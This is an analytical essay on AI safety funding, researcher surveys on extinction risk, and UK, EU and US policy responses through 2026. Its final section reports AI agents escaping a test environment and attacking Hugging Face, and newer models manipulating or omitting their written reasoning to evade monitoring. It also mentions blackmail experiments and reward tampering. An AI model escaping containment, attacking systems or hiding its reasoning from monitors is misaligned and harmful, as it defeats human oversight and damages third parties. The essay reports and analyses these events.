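Philanthropists were funding AI safety research long before the pause letter. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, reports that the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. The figure comes from a 2023 forum post, so much of the money had probably been granted before the letter appeared. Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund made its grants in 2022 and had also closed before the letter, when his cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt. These donors had come across the argument about AI catastrophe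 in books, on forums and through each other. Newspaper coverage in 2023 can't have persuaded them, though it may have helped to bring in governments later.

### How people enter the field

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical computer science student who worries about the ethics of AI. She joins a student group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows online forums and takes a job building language models, reading safety papers in her spare time. Eventually she notices that the community that shaped these decisions is also influencing companies, universities and governments.

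The student is invented, but Ahmed and colleagues say that many real people have followed a similar path. They studied the community's forums and career advice, its forecasts about AI, its research papers and its prize competitions. They argue that these activities reinforce each other and form an "epistemic culture", meaning a shared set of values and ways of producing knowledge. For example, the forecasts give people a reason to join the community, and the people who join write the papers.

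*The case for AI safety capacity building work* describes a 2023 survey in which a funder asked people to list the four most important influences on their career, without suggesting answers. Sixty percent named at least one programme or organisation that the funder was funding. University groups came up most often (25 percent), followed by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours (20 percent) and conferences on effective altruism (12 percent), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The funder had an interest in this result, and people can't know what they would have done without a student group. Still, the survey suggests that a warning changes careers mainly when a nearby club or adviser can tell people what to do about it.

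Applications to AI safety programmes have multiplied many times over, according to *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), an essay by the head of the think tank CeSIA. But AI jobs of every kind became more attractive after ChatGPT appeared at the end of 2022. To estimate how much of the rise came from fear of catastrophe, someone would have to compare it with applications to ordinary machine learning courses over the same years.

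Ahmed and colleagues think outsiders need to understand this culture before they can evaluate its claims, because its moral convictions and claims to knowledge are so closely tied. This seems reasonable, since agreement within a community is weaker evidence than it appears if the same foundation pays for the forecasts, the career advice and the research. However, they deliberately left other communities out of their study, so it can't show that AI safety is unusual. Economists also train their own students, award each other prizes and apply to the same few funders.

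### What counts as safety

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find it appealing to define AI safety as research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, but they point out that this doesn't fit the way many safety researchers and organisations talk about their field. If safety instead means preventing extinction, someone who works on, say, biased medical software isn't a safety researcher and probably can't apply for safety funding, though she could under the broader definition.

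Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, worry that the narrower meaning of "AI safety" may exclude people who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and make people who doubt the extinction forecasts resist safety measures in general. To find out what safety researchers work on, they searched two large databases of academic papers on 1 November 2023 for work that combined AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers, added 117 by following references from 11 influential ones, and kept 383 after reading them.

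Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers into eight groups by the kind of risk each one addressed. The largest group covered problems caused by noise and outliers, such as a system misclassifying a picture because some of its training data was mislabelled. The smallest covered undesirable behaviour, and included the few papers on existential risk alongside work on systems that tamper with their own reward signal. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a broad field that grew out of ordinary engineering, and that associating it with extinction misrepresents it.

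Their method makes this conclusion a little too easy to reach. A search for "robust" returns many papers about robustness to noise, whose writers may never have thought of themselves as safety researchers. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that their search also left out most preprints and all the discussion on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where people who worry about extinction publish much of their work. The review shows that many researchers work on making AI safe without mentioning extinction. But Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh didn't ask anyone who had stayed out of the field, so their review can't show that talk of extinction keeps people away.

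Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, have better evidence of a division between the two fields. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers about safety (such as deceptive or uncontrollable systems) or ethics (such as bias and accountability) from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 percent of collaborations were within the same field.

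Roytburg and Miller have weaker evidence for their claim that a handful of people hold the two camps together. The best-connected 5 percent of authors lay on 88.1 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers, but the figure was still 86.4 percent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. Most of the concentration therefore arises because some academics have far more co-authors than others. Among authors with two or more papers, 51 percent had used vocabulary from both fields. The divide is real, but many people have worked on both sides of it, and we can't tell from the study whether warnings about extinction caused the divide.

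### Tests inside companies

Some warnings are much easier to test than others. Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, promising stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. By 2025 one of the policy's thresholds was the ability to significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. In May 2025 the company applied the stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached this threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar threshold for help with biological weapons.

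A threshold creates regular work because somebody has to write questions about pathogens, find people who can judge the answers and repeat the exercise for the next model. It also gives outside researchers a reason to run laboratory trials of whether AI helps beginners. Loi and colleagues looked at job advertisements from Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August 2025 and found that both companies gave priority to weapons tests. They agreed with that priority but objected that there were fewer research jobs on AI's effects on society. One day's advertisements show which staff a company wants to add, but provide little evidence of the staff it already has.

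These thresholds deal with people who misuse AI. A convincing test of whether a model would try to take control by itself is much harder to design, as Summerfield and colleagues' criticism of the blackmail experiments showed. Companies that rely on thresholds may therefore learn most about the dangers that are easiest to measure. They also write their own thresholds and can change them. Anthropic's founders were worried about catastrophe before they started the company, so public warnings may have had little to do with the policy.

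### Five percent and three percent

Two large surveys seem to give opposite answers on whether AI researchers in general think catastrophe deserves this attention. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) presents a survey run for AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. Newspapers covering it reported that researchers saw a 5 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) presents a survey run at University College London and reports that only 3 percent of researchers put existential risk first.

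| | Grace and colleagues | O'Donovan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date of survey | Autumn 2023 | June and July 2024 |
| People invited | About 20,000 authors from six leading AI conferences and journals | 99,516 authors of AI papers on a preprint website |
| Responses analysed | 2,778 | 4,260 |
| Response rate | About 15% | About 4% |
| Payment | $50 | None |
| Question | How likely is AI to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment"? | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" |
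| Result | Median of 5% | 3.4% named existential risk |

The results don't conflict. Suppose a hundred researchers all think there is a 5 percent chance that AI will end humanity and a 90 percent chance that it will flood the internet with misinformation. If each is asked for their main worry, all hundred might name misinformation. The median estimate of extinction would then be 5 percent, even though none of them named extinction.

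An open question with room for one answer also makes every worry look rare. O'Donovan and colleagues sorted 3,718 answers into 51 categories, and the most common, malicious use, accounted for only 10.6 percent. Bias got 4.5 percent and privacy 4.0 percent, so it would have been just as fair to report that hardly any AI researchers worry about bias. The categories also split up related fears. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 percent figure for existential risk is incomplete. A further 4.0 percent of answers were about alignment and control, 2.0 percent about advanced AI and 1.0 percent about human disempowerment. Adding these to existential risk gives 10.4 percent at most, since one answer could go into up to three categories. Some of the people worried about malicious use may also have been thinking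 of engineered diseases.

It is odd for researchers to give extinction a 5 percent chance and yet worry more about fake news. Most people would refuse to board a plane with a 5 percent chance of crashing. Perhaps researchers worry more about problems that are close and that they can do something about, or perhaps many of them don't really believe the 5 percent estimate.

There are good reasons to suspect the second explanation. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says its researchers put three versions of the extinction question to randomly chosen groups. The median answer was 5 percent when the question was about AI advances in general, 5 percent when it covered only the next hundred years, and 10 percent when it was about extinction caused by people's inability to control AI. Loss of control is only one way AI could end humanity, so this looks like the conjunction fallacy again. The FAQ also mentions a study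 in which people gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning. AI Impacts replies that researchers who meant a tiny number would have entered 0 or 1 percent, and that nobody has repeated the study's result.

Critics have also objected to the survey's questions and sample. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some required people to assume machines would one day outperform humans at every task. That assumption is disputed. In the University College London survey, 51 percent said that AI research would inevitably lead to artificial general intelligence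 and 24 percent disagreed, according to Tech Brew (2025). But the question behind the best-known 5 percent figure doesn't include the assumption Dietterich criticized. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face complained that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

AI Impacts has also taken money from Open Philanthropy and other funders linked to effective altruism, and some researchers suspect that this influenced the survey questions. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, says that she has written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI driving humanity extinct. Her group's data are a stronger defence. The invitation didn't mention risk, and the median answer was also 5 percent among people who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines. So the figure can't be the result of enthusiasts being more likely to respond. But if people who have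 barely thought about the question give the same answer as everyone else, respondents may just mean that the outcome is unlikely but they can't rule it out.

That would still mean that most researchers aren't willing to dismiss the danger, which is how AI Impacts suggests reading the result. AI Impacts also concedes that researchers often seem more concerned about other problems. A more precise question helps a bit. In mid-2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a panel of AI experts for the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate for such a catastrophe by 2050 was 1 percent if AI progresses slowly and 5 percent if it progresses rapidly.

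Grace and colleagues found that researchers broadly agreed that work on reducing AI's risks should get higher priority. More than half also thought that misinformation, worsening inequality and authoritarian control of populations deserved substantial or extreme concern. The researchers would probably support a bigger budget for safety in the broad sense that Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh prefer. O'Donovan and colleagues go further and want policymakers and researchers to concentrate on risks that already worry the public. The number of people who worry about a risk can't justify that by itself, because a problem that worries few people may be the one that needs funding.

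### New money or somebody else's

Critics apply the distraction hypothesis to research budgets too. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) argue in *AI going rogue?* that speculation about existential risk hinders regulation of the harm AI does now. Loi and colleagues think the problem lies in the reasoning, because a funder who multiplies even a small chance of extinction by all the people who might ever live will rank that risk above any present injustice.

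That explains why a funder might neglect present harm, but it doesn't show whether any funder has cut its spending on it. Suppose a foundation spends £10 million a year on AI research, including £4 million on bias. If it raises its budget to £15 million and spends the extra money on alignment, bias researchers lose no money, although their share falls from 40 percent to 27 percent. If it keeps its budget at £10 million and moves £2 million from bias to alignment, bias researchers lose half their funding. People can therefore disagree about the same foundation because some quote shares and others quote amounts.

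The Alignment Project probably contains both new money and money diverted from other research. OpenAI was unlikely to have spent its £5.6 million on studies of bias instead. UK Research and Innovation, a public body that also backed the project, funds research of every kind and could have spent its contribution on something else. In *Strengthening AI Resilience*, the UK AI Security Institute, which is also behind the Alignment Project, announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 each for protecting systems such as healthcare and financial markets from AI-related disruption. These come to £4 million at most, about a seventh of the alignment fund. The institute evidently gave alignment more money, but we can't tell whether the resilience programme would have been larger without the alignment fund.

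Publication counts show no sign that safety research has overwhelmed ethics research. Roytburg and Miller counted 2,874 papers purely about safety and 2,959 purely about ethics, each less than 3 percent of all papers at the 12 conferences. These totals cover the whole period, so they could hide a shift from one to the other. But more than nine in ten papers were about neither subject, so a new safety researcher is more likely to have come from another part of AI than from ethics.

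Grant records could settle much of the argument over whether alignment funding displaces other research. Each funder's spending by subject and year, starting well before 2023, would show whether money for bias or privacy research fell at the funders that took up alignment and held steady at those that didn't. The Alignment Project's roughly 740 unsuccessful applications would also be useful. Researchers who narrowly missed a grant should resemble those who narrowly won one, so comparing what the two groups publish over the next few years would show what work the winners gave up. Critics would have a stronger case if that work was on discrimination than if it was in pure mathematics.

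### The case for less research

In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, the head of CeSIA argues that people worried about AI catastrophe are doing too much research. The essay says that the field already knows enough to act and that further effort would do more good if spent persuading policymakers. It estimates that American AI governance has 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and attributes this partly to research's higher status. In 2023, 84 of the European Commission's 97 senior meetings on AI were with industry and 12 were with civil society.

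The essay's best example is DNA screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer has asked for something dangerous. Experts have recommended it for years and the American government's AI plan mentions it, but it still isn't compulsory, and more papers about it probably won't change that.

Other parts of the argument are weaker. The essay argues that almost nobody is warning of catastrophe, based on a search of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, of which 32 discussed biological risk and only one used the word "takeover". But some of this silence is tactical. The essay itself describes about ten organisations that privately took catastrophe seriously but sent in a joint document naming no specific risk, because they feared officials would stop reading. The essay also cites an estimate by the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that strong international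 cooperation could cut the chance of an AI takeover from about 45 percent to 7 percent, though Greenblatt has since lowered his estimate of the benefit.

The writer admits to having "skin in this game", since CeSIA does the kind of work the essay wants funders to support. The writer also accepts that nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, which is a large exception to the claim that we know enough. Advocates depend on researchers for their evidence, and a minister who asks a scientist about the blackmail experiments may hear how artificial they were. If funders follow the essay's advice without increasing their budgets, they will have to take the money for persuasion from research on catastrophe.

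## How governments took up extinction risk in 2023 and what became of it

Before 2023, British politicians mostly set aside the idea of superintelligent machines. In 2018 a House of Lords committee considered the idea and decided that the real risks of AI were "far more mundane, yet still pressing", such as biased software and the dominance of a few technology companies. In 2022 the government told regulators to focus on serious risks, not "hypothetical" ones. But in November 2023 the government brought the United States, China and about 25 other governments to Bletchley Park to discuss the dangers of the most advanced AI.

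*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces how this happened. The three wrote it for the Centre for the Governance of AI, and Anderljung was lead author of a 2023 proposal to regulate the most powerful models, so they are partly describing a debate they took part in.

### From a white paper to Bletchley

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's government published a white paper that proposed regulating the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The government called specific rules for systems like ChatGPT "premature". That spring it also put £100 million into a taskforce on foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots. From the start, the taskforce's brief included safety, but also giving Britain its own capabilities and getting the technology into wide use.

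The pause letter appeared at about the same time as the white paper. The Conservative MP Damian Collins soon cited it in the House of Commons, arguing that companies should have to show their systems are safe. Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI start-ups who signed the letter, warned in the *Financial Times* in April that "God-like AI" could bring about "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race". According to Longreads (2023), he asked companies to spend more on alignment, to collaborate instead of competing, and to accept some government oversight.

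On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), they discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The extinction statement came out six days later, so its publication can't explain that wording, though the same three men signed it. Ritchie and colleagues say the company heads also suggested that Britain could lead an international summit. In June Sunak announced one, refocused the taskforce on safety and appointed Hogarth to lead the taskforce.

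The government's taskforce on foundation models is easier to connect to a public warning than anything else governments did in 2023. Its funding was already in place, and its emphasis changed within a few months when it was led by a man who had published one of the warnings. The arrival of ChatGPT explains why the government wanted a taskforce, but not so well why a government looking for economic growth put it under someone who wanted to slow the AI race.

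Sunak had other motives too. Britain had left the EU and was looking for a role, and he said he wanted it to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation". The summit was also an old idea. The Lords committee that found the risks of AI mundane had proposed holding one in London, on ethics, by the end of 2019. We would expect a ready-made proposal like this under Kingdon's model.

At Bletchley, 29 signatories, including China, the United States and the EU, endorsed a declaration that noted particular risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. Governments and developers agreed to work together on testing models, and the summit set up a panel to report regularly on the science. Britain turned its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind. Its aim was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances. Jack Clark, a co-founder of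 Anthropic, said he would once have expected such a body to "go extraordinarily wrong", but that it had run large tests as soon as it had access to a model.

None of this obliged companies to do anything. Shortly before the summit, Sunak said in a speech that the country should not rely on AI companies "marking their own homework", and that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". Peter Kyle, then Labour's technology spokesman, called him an "inaction man". Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. After becoming the minister responsible, Kyle recommended "a bit of sense of humility" towards companies that spend more on innovation than the British state does. No law setting such rules had appeared by July 2025. In October 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government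 was still struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover.

### Whether a sense of crisis changed the policy

In *Generative AI, generating crisis* (2025), Sarah Cheung, a doctoral student at the University of Edinburgh, argues that the new AI models of late 2022 and early 2023 set off widespread concern about "existential threats", and that Britain changed its approach in response. This concern, she argues, presented AI as a danger to humanity's shared interest. Cheung used a form of policy analysis that emphasises the role of ideas, examining how people in government came to see something as a problem and what that made them willing to do. She suggests that "digital agenda-setting power" over policymakers is becoming a distinct kind of power.

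The dates support her. But Ritchie and colleagues say that Britain kept its hands-off approach to regulation in the same period. Both accounts can be right, because the change produced a summit and an institute but left the law much as it was. Case studies by Chatham House may help explain why. In them, whether effective governance follows depends not only on framing something as a crisis but also on who has the authority to act, whether there are established ways to coordinate, and whether the main actors' incentives line up. Sunak could redirect a taskforce and send out invitations without Parliament, but he would have needed it to pass a law. Ritchie and colleagues think that fear of losing American investment may have kept Labour from legislating.

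A study of one country can't easily separate the effect of extinction fears from that of everything else that happened in those months, and an analysis designed to bring out the role of ideas is likely to find that they had one. Cheung also has a view about what the policy should be, having already argued in *Regulating Generative AI Threats and Social Commons in the Public Interest* (2024) that regulators should not sidestep concerns that are "messier and more mundane than the imminent demise of humankind". Her finding may still be right, and we can check it against the responses of other countries that heard the same warnings in the same months.

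### A sentence in Brussels

In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen quoted the extinction statement to the European Parliament and proposed a global framework for AI. The framework had three pillars, "guardrails, governance and guiding innovation" (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2023). These are hard to object to, and the speech did not oblige anyone to act on them.

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, mainly to deal with harmful uses of AI, and Oldenburg and Papyshev say that scholarship on present harms informed it. In June 2023 the European Parliament added transparency requirements for general-purpose systems. Later that year negotiators agreed on stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", initially those trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). Only a handful of models had used that much computation. Their developers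 must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

The Act's timing and text both allow for some influence from the warnings. Recital 110, the part of the preamble that explains systemic risk, mentions weapons, problems of human control and models that copy themselves, alongside bias and disinformation. Ritchie and colleagues give a less dramatic reason for the tier, that a few very large systems seemed likely to play an outsized role in the market. Ideas from the debate about catastrophe probably got into the Act, but there is no evidence that von der Leyen's speech or the statement she quoted put them there. The best place to look for such evidence would be dated drafts from the negotiations.

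A more direct link appeared later. Bareis and colleagues point out that in October 2024 Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the extinction statement, became chair of one of the working groups on the code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code sets out how companies can meet the Act's requirements. But Bengio is also one of the most eminent AI researchers in the world, so the Commission had good reason to choose him whether or not it shared his fears.

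### An order in Washington and the people around it

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered discrimination, privacy and AI's effects on workers as well as catastrophe. Section 4 required companies developing models more powerful than any then in existence to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. The order's definition of these models refers to help with weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks and the evasion of human control, so the fear of an AI acting on its own became part of a legal duty.

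In speeches the vocabulary was looser. When Vice President Kamala Harris talked about AI's "existential threats" at Bletchley, one of her examples was disinformation.

That remark appears in a letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), in which Ted Cruz, the committee's senior Republican, demanded to know who had written section 4. He suspected the RAND Corporation, a think tank whose president, Jason Matheny, had said that it helped with the order. A spokesperson described this help as initial recommendations for some provisions, but POLITICO reported that RAND staff had provided "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4. Cruz also said that the order contains all six recommendations a RAND official had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023.

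Drafts are much better evidence of influence than a quotation in a speech. The six recommendations are weaker evidence than they seem, because the White House had said in July that it was already working on an executive order. By September, RAND may simply have been telling the Senate what it was also telling the White House.

Cruz is hostile to the order, which he describes as a plan to control what Americans can say. He also wrongly calls Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of AI companies, when it is a separate foundation backed by a co-founder of Facebook. But Open Philanthropy's records confirm the funding he complains about, a $10.5 million gift to RAND as part of the foundation's work on risks from advanced AI, to be spent at Matheny's discretion. Matheny divided it among a training programme, RAND's graduate school, a centre for research on China and a fund for research on technology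 and security. He was also one of the trustees overseeing Anthropic when the order came out.

*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarises an earlier POLITICO investigation into Open Philanthropy's influence in Congress. POLITICO found that the foundation was funding the salaries of more than a dozen fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer led the Senate's inquiry into AI regulation, and each of his three main lieutenants on the subject had a fellow working on AI or a related subject. Another fellow had come straight from OpenAI to the office of Richard Blumenthal, a senator who wanted to license AI. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay for staff in this way.

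The Horizon Institute for Public Service places fellows in government offices and started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The argument for the programme is that lawmakers were slow to understand social media and the gig economy and will be slow to understand AI without help. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that most of Horizon's fellows have backgrounds in AI or biotechnology.

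A fellow can affect what a senator hears about. Lazzaro's account gives no example of a bill that changed because of a fellow, so it is better evidence of access than of influence. She also reports that five big technology companies (Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta) put almost $69 million into federal lobbying in 2022. Anyone who argues that paying a dozen fellows' salaries determined American AI policy also has to account for the effect of that lobbying.

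The British taskforce had similar connections. Byline Times (2023) reported that one of its members, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, had worked at OpenAI until 2021. When Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, he was advising Open Philanthropy and living with its executive director. His research centre partnered with the government for the summit. The government did not answer when asked whether he still had a financial interest in OpenAI. People who have spent years on AI catastrophe mostly know each other and share a few funders, so a government that wants their expertise will have trouble avoiding conflicts of interest, but it can at least publish them.

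### What 2025 undid

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. RAND researchers had warned in 2024 that a new president could overturn it, and had suggested that Congress consider something more permanent.

The following month Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration of the next big AI summit, in Paris. Days later Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of Parliament's science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government said the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech", and Hogarth insisted its focus had been on security "from the start", according to Fortune (2025). The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government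 agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Kyle also said the work "won't change". In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

Rachovitsa (2025), in *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, sees this as a sharp turn away from safety in both countries. The British institute removed phrases such as "unequal outcomes" from its public material and replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience". American officials told scientists working with the renamed centre to drop the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness".

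She is right about the vocabulary, but goes too far in saying that both bodies now deal only with security, which she defines as protection from outside threats and malicious people. Five months after its change of name, the British institute opened the Alignment Project, which is about AI systems that do things nobody intended. Most of the work it gave up was on present harms to fairness and free expression. Bias and free speech were the subjects most likely to annoy the new administration in Washington, which probably explains the choice better than the distraction hypothesis does. The government kept weapons on its shortened list, as that hypothesis would predict, but it also kept fraud and child abuse, which are present harms too.

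The table shows what happened to the main things that governments created or obtained in 2023 and 2024.

| What governments created or obtained | Did it bind companies? | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| British AI Safety Institute | No | Renamed in February 2025, still testing models |
| American AI Safety Institute | No | Renamed in June 2025, missed two rounds of joint international tests |
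| Reporting duty in Biden's order | Yes | Revoked in January 2025 |
| AI Act's duties for the largest models | Yes | Part of EU law since August 2024 |
| Promises by 16 companies at the Seoul summit to manage AI risks | No | Some of the companies have since reported on their safety practices under a G7 scheme |
| International report on AI safety | No | First full edition in 2025, by 100 experts under Bengio |
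| International network of AI safety institutes | No | Rejected a British and American proposal to rename it |

Most of the measures that survived had never required companies to do anything. Of the two binding measures, the one that was a law lasted, while the other depended on the president's support.

The tests survived because they are useful under either name. Testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon takes the same staff and questions whether a minister calls it safety or security. Rachovitsa quotes the director of South Korea's institute as saying, in response to tensions over the new British and American policies, that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear". The British institute has also kept its access to the top of government under three prime ministers. Its two directors wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete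 and Burnikell, 2026), dated 29 November. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, credits the institute with keeping Britain in touch with the United States and China, but asks whether it is still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grow.

### Whether the big companies gained

Critics say that talk of extinction gave the largest AI companies a role in making policy, led to rules that they could afford to follow and smaller rivals couldn't, and focused public discussion on future risks instead of the harm the companies were already doing.

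The heads of AI companies did get access to the British government. Rishi Sunak met three of them in May 2023, and the New Statesman reports that Demis Hassabis briefed him that year on whether AI posed an existential threat. But Hassabis was also the guest at a cabinet meeting under Keir Starmer in November 2024, at which ministers agreed on the government's commitment to AI. By then the government mostly wanted to hear what AI could do for the country. Hassabis runs one of the world's leading AI laboratories, in London, so he would probably get a hearing in Downing Street whatever he said about extinction.

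Whether small companies can afford to comply depends on the rule. A licence that every developer needs is a serious obstacle for a small company, while a threshold like the AI Act's exempts small companies until they try to catch up with the leaders. Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge that critics of this approach still worry it would centralise power.

In 2024, California legislators considered SB 1047, a bill that the Center for AI Safety had helped to draft. It would have required safety testing for the most advanced models, set up an oversight board and made companies legally liable. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, which is evidence against the idea that the big companies wanted rules about catastrophe to keep out competitors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

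A cynic can reply that the companies wanted to talk about regulation but never wanted the regulation itself. Altman had asked senators for licensing the year before. This is a better theory, and it fits Britain quite well, since Britain held a summit, set up an institute that depended on the companies' cooperation, and passed no law. But it fits the EU badly. Kayser-Bril says that official documents on AI risk from before 2023 never mentioned the collapse of society, and that von der Leyen pushed to water down much of the AI Act a few months after she quoted the extinction statement. Yet the Act that emerged contained new duties aimed at the companies that were supposedly benefiting.

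### What the warnings may have crowded out

The best British evidence of crowding out is about funding. The white paper left harm from AI to existing regulators, which were already short of resources. The legal scholar Sanchez-Graells, in *What's the rush*, complained in 2023 that most of the funding and practical power was going elsewhere, including to the taskforce. But some of that money was for promoting AI, and is unlikely to have gone to regulators even if nobody had mentioned extinction. The decision not to have a general AI law also came before the warnings. Boris Johnson's government had chosen light-touch regulation by 2021, when its stated worries were about bias and jobs.

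Others thought the warnings were drawing attention away from business. ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’* quotes two think-tank analysts, Daniel Castro and Hodan Omaar, who called the summit's emphasis on existential risk "misguided" and feared that safety measures would slow the adoption of useful AI. Although they disagree with Kayser-Bril about almost everything else, they also thought the government was worrying about the wrong thing.

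Rules on present harms went ahead in all three places. Most of the AI Act deals with these harms. In the United States, the rules came from the same executive order as the reporting duty. The Center for American Progress describes guidance from March 2024 that set minimum safeguards wherever federal agencies use AI in ways that affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had until December to comply, including by reducing the risk of algorithmic discrimination (GZERO Media, 2024). The Trump administration replaced that guidance in April 2025, so the election hurt both kinds of rule. In late 2025 the British government announced laws to stop people from using AI to make child abuse images. The laws would let developers and child protection groups safely test whether models can produce such images (Influence, 2025).

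These rules show that concern about extinction didn't drive out everything else, though there might have been more such rules without it. Bareis and colleagues are right that politicians have limited attention. The American order is the best evidence against a simple trade-off, because it addressed both kinds of harm.

Bareis and colleagues also claim that the story of catastrophic AI is "creating political lock-in effects", meaning that early choices make it harder to change course later. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe an earlier use of the idea, for national AI strategies, in which investments have to produce returns and promises have to be kept. The worry is that governments that have organised themselves around extinction risk will continue to do so even if the case for doing so weakens.

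The evidence for this lock-in is mixed. Bareis and colleagues' examples include SB 1047, which failed, and a president was able to cancel the American reporting duty on his own. If the frame had locked governments in, policies based on it ought to have been harder to block or cancel. Lock-in is more plausible for organisations. The British institute still tests for the dangers it was set up to study, even though the prime minister who created it has left office and it has been renamed. A future government that wants it to work on bias again will have to hire people, while the staff who test for weapons risks are already there.

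## The insider warnings of September 2026 and the official response

The warnings of 2023 were about what AI systems might do one day. By September 2026, companies had reported their own models breaking into other people's computers, and the loudest warnings came from people who were building such models or had recently stopped building them. So much happened within a few weeks that it is easy to credit the most famous warning with everything that followed.

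### From the summer's break-ins to the White House

The Washington Times (2026) reported that in July, OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. About a week apart, OpenAI and Anthropic announced break-ins by their models. Both companies paused some tests while they added safeguards, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*.

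On 28 July, employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day more than 1,200 people had signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026). The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Willison, 2026), but did not say when anyone should use those tools.

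The table lists the main events that followed. The dates for the bill, the president's remarks and the poll come from an anonymous essay, SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 September | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announce a bill to ban superintelligence |
| 6 September | Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, publishes "An Alien Mind" |
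| 8 September | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic |
| By 9 September | Evan Hubinger of Anthropic publicly backs Coxon |
| 11 and 13 September | President Trump dismisses the fear of extinction |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier" |
| 13–15 September | POLITICO's poll |
| 23 September | Sanders and Casar unveil the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act |
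| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence |

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) warned that one of OpenAI's methods for detecting bad behaviour was becoming less reliable. The company reads the reasoning that its models write out as they work, and tries not to reward or punish that reasoning in training, so that a model has no direct incentive to hide a bad plan there. But he wrote that newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. He also wrote that the agents that attacked Hugging Face kept to a rule against tricking people but did other things that went against the spirit of their training.

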